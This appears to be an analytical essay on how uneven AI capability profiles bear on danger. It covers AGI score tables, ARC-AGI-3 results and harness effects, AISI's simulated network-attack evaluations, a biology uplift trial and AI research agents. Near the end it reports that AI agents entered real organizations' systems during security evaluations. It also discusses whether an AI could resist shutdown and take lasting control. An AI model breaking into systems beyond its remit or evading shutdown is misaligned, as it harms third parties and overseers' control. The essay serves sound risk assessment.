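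| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Even this table understates how uneven the models are, because the scale stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. A model that solved research problems in mathematics would still score 10. The scale doesn't measure how far a system exceeds people, and some dangers depend on that.

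Three of the ten abilities concern memory. GPT-5 scored 4 of the 10 points for working memory: both points for text, neither of the two for sound, one of the four for images and video, and one of the two for combining different kinds of input. Both models scored zero on the storage tests, which check whether a system can learn something new and remember it later, such as an address the user mentioned that morning. For retrieval, GPT-5 got four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

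A person who couldn't form new memories would need constant care. Developers work around the same problem in a model by putting everything it needs, such as all the code for a program, into its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. They also add search tools, which let a model look up facts instead of recalling them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general ability.

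The warning is fair as a point about whether GPT-5 has a mind like ours, but it matters less to whether GPT-5 is dangerous, because a substitute for memory may work well enough to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that long contexts take a lot of compute and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information. If so, poor storage gives some protection against harms that take a long time to carry out, at least until somebody finds a better substitute.

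GPT-5's total of 57 depends on adding the scores together. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions, and doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also reports geometric means, which are calculated by multiplying n scores together and taking the nth root. One score near zero therefore pulls the result down however high the others are. As percentages, GPT-5's four working-memory scores are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is about 44, but the paper reports a geometric mean of 1.9. A true zero would make the geometric mean exactly 0, so the calculation presumably replaces zeros with a tiny number. A strict geometric mean of all ten abilities would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

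The ordinary average lets any strength make up for any weakness, whereas the geometric mean comes close to treating every weakness as a bottleneck. Neither works well for judging danger, because a weakness that blocks one route to harm may not affect another. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile of abilities along with the total score.

### Newer profiles and the "jagged frontier"

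*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports how AI models scored on parts of the Wechsler scale, a standard intelligence test for adults. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st percentile for perceptual reasoning, which involves pictures and patterns. The working-memory result seems to contradict GPT-5's 4 out of 10, probably because the Wechsler scale measures working memory mainly with digits and mental arithmetic, while Hendrycks and colleagues give eight of their ten points to sound, images and combinations of inputs.

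AI models are probably better than people at recalling sequences of digits, an advantage Russell credited to chimpanzees. It would be odd to judge how dangerous the models are by whether they have this ability.

Two other recent profiles find weaknesses that seem more relevant to danger. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), the best model beat all three human groups on 9 of 13 cognitive functions, but models were weak at self-awareness and at *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. Scores also varied more among models, with an average range of 45 points compared with 9 for the human groups. Part of that difference may arise because the human scores are group averages, which hide differences between individuals.

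*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several systems. Two Gemini 3 models from Google had the highest overall estimates, but the systems had much the same strengths and weaknesses. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions, using means to reach ends and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest. If this pattern holds more widely, a team of AI systems from different companies would have trouble compensating for one another's weaknesses.

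Poor metacognition can also stop a system from using the substitutes it already has. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, working on a chess endgame problem. The agent had already loaded a chess library that could check whether its proposed positions were valid. Even after several failures, it continued with a method that wasn't working instead of using the library to check them. The paper concedes that a later release may fix this failure.

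A common name for this unevenness is the "jagged frontier", a phrase from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The frontier is the boundary between what AI can and can't do well, and it is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it finished about 12 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced better work. On a task designed to be beyond GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it.

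In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and Rader (2026) still use the phrase. They write that humans remain better at staying reliable over long tasks, solving genuinely new problems, knowing the limits of their own knowledge, learning from few examples, and acting in the physical world.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs reasoning tests for AI, calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description of language models. In its view, today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. Their uneven abilities would then mostly reflect what companies have chosen to train for and how easily they can check the results. This fits the models' strength in programming, where a test can show whether the code works. It also suggests that a weakness would probably last only until someone has the means and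 a reason to remove it.

### Puzzle games and a network attack

The foundation's test provides one of the sharpest contrasts in ability within a single model. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a handful of actions. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowledge from books is little help.

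The score measures efficiency. If a capable human tester completes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above the human standard. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25 percent, and ten times as many earns 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total.

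Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 percent, when the test was released in March 2026. A model could get that score without finishing any game, by completing only the first of five levels in each one and using about 3.7 times as many actions as the human standard.

The foundation also says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the ones used for official scores. People were still far ahead of Opus 4.6, but by less than the difference between 0.50 and 100 percent.

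The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model, Opus 4.6, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It never completed the whole attack, and a partial attack may do no damage. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

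The contrast is even sharper for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 percent on the games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it. Anyone who had inferred from the games that it couldn't carry out a long series of steps would have been wrong about the attack.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. No defenders tried to stop the model, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems. The institute cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

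### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent

The weakness at puzzle games did not last long. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness. A *harness* is the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent. In one series of runs with that harness, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

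The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. At low reasoning effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 17.5 to 98 percent.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at every turn, using only its past moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3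 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

Poor memory can be a bottleneck for an AI, and changing two settings can remove much of it. Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only with the official harness could have mistaken a limit of the harness for a limit of the model. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. With a harness developed by researchers at Duke, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

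Some of the improvement on the games might also come from practice on similar ones. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had learned the format of its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. During one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for colors without being told them. The official ARC-AGI-3 games are private, which makes this kind of preparation harder but does not rule it out. ARC Prize still calls Astra a "step-function change" in ability. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

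Some gaps last longer. GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4, and both scored 0 for storing memories, while the score for reasoning rose from 0 to 7. An argument for safety that relies on a weakness therefore needs evidence that the weakness exists and will last.

### Harm by a narrow system

An AI can also do harm because of a weakness. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone.

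The car was worse than an attentive driver at recognizing a pedestrian, and this contributed to her death. When a narrow system does this kind of harm, the fact that it performs worse than people is a reason to worry, and the most important question is what people have put it in charge of.

A narrow system might also be dangerous because of what it does well. Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and another could carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. They define both types by the harm such a system could do, so neither would need to match an adult across the ten abilities.

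### Harm by a person using an AI

A person and an AI can each supply some abilities the other lacks. If they cooperate perfectly, the pair is at least as strong in each ability as whichever of them is stronger in it, so the pair is weak only where both are weak. But cooperation is often far from perfect. Consultants in Dell'Acqua's study did worse with GPT-4 than without it when they trusted it on a task it did badly.

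The best laboratory test of this had a reassuring result, though it is less conclusive than the headline figures make it seem. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

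Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

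The AI group did get further through the tasks, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked stages. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

The trial suggests that the novices' lack of skill and knowledge limited what each pair could do. A chatbot can't handle equipment, so each pair relied on the novice's manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. The models also made frequent mistakes in one of the harder tasks, and a novice may not know enough to notice a wrong answer. A pair could therefore fail even where the AI knew more than the person.

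An experienced biologist would have both the manual skill and the judgment that the novices lacked, so we can infer little from the result about what experts could do with AI. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result doesn't apply well to computer crime either, because a model can do much of that work without physical help from a person. In AISI's simulation, people supplied only the instruction, the network access and the computing power.

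### Harm by a system acting alone

An AI's own weaknesses matter more when no person supplies the judgment it lacks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The two papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a major conference.

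The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven researchers who answered a survey question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from them.

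One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their papers did not meet their own standard.

The agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Repeated attempts didn't make up for the weakness because the agents kept revising the same unpromising project. A human supervisor who read the first review might have told them to start again.

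This is evidence that these models, at least, can't improve themselves without help. It comes from only two papers, though, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of AI development requires open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving a score that a computer can check, poor research judgment will be less of an obstacle.

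A system can do serious harm on its own without being able to do good research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had entered the systems of real organizations during security evaluations. Nobody had intended to target those organizations, so the harm didn't depend on a malicious user. People had built the evaluations, provided the computers and set hacking tasks, so the agents did not act entirely on their own. But they did not need to surpass people at everything to break into someone else's system.

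These incidents show that harm short of catastrophe is already possible, but not that an AI could take lasting control of anything, because the companies found out and could still shut the agents down. To keep control, a system would have to carry on for months or years while people tried to stop it. The agents in the research study had trouble carrying on for six days with nobody opposing them. Their poor sense of time and their reluctance to abandon a failing approach are much better reasons to doubt that such systems could take over than a low score on a memory test. Developers have good reason to fix both weaknesses, though, because they make the agents less useful to customers.
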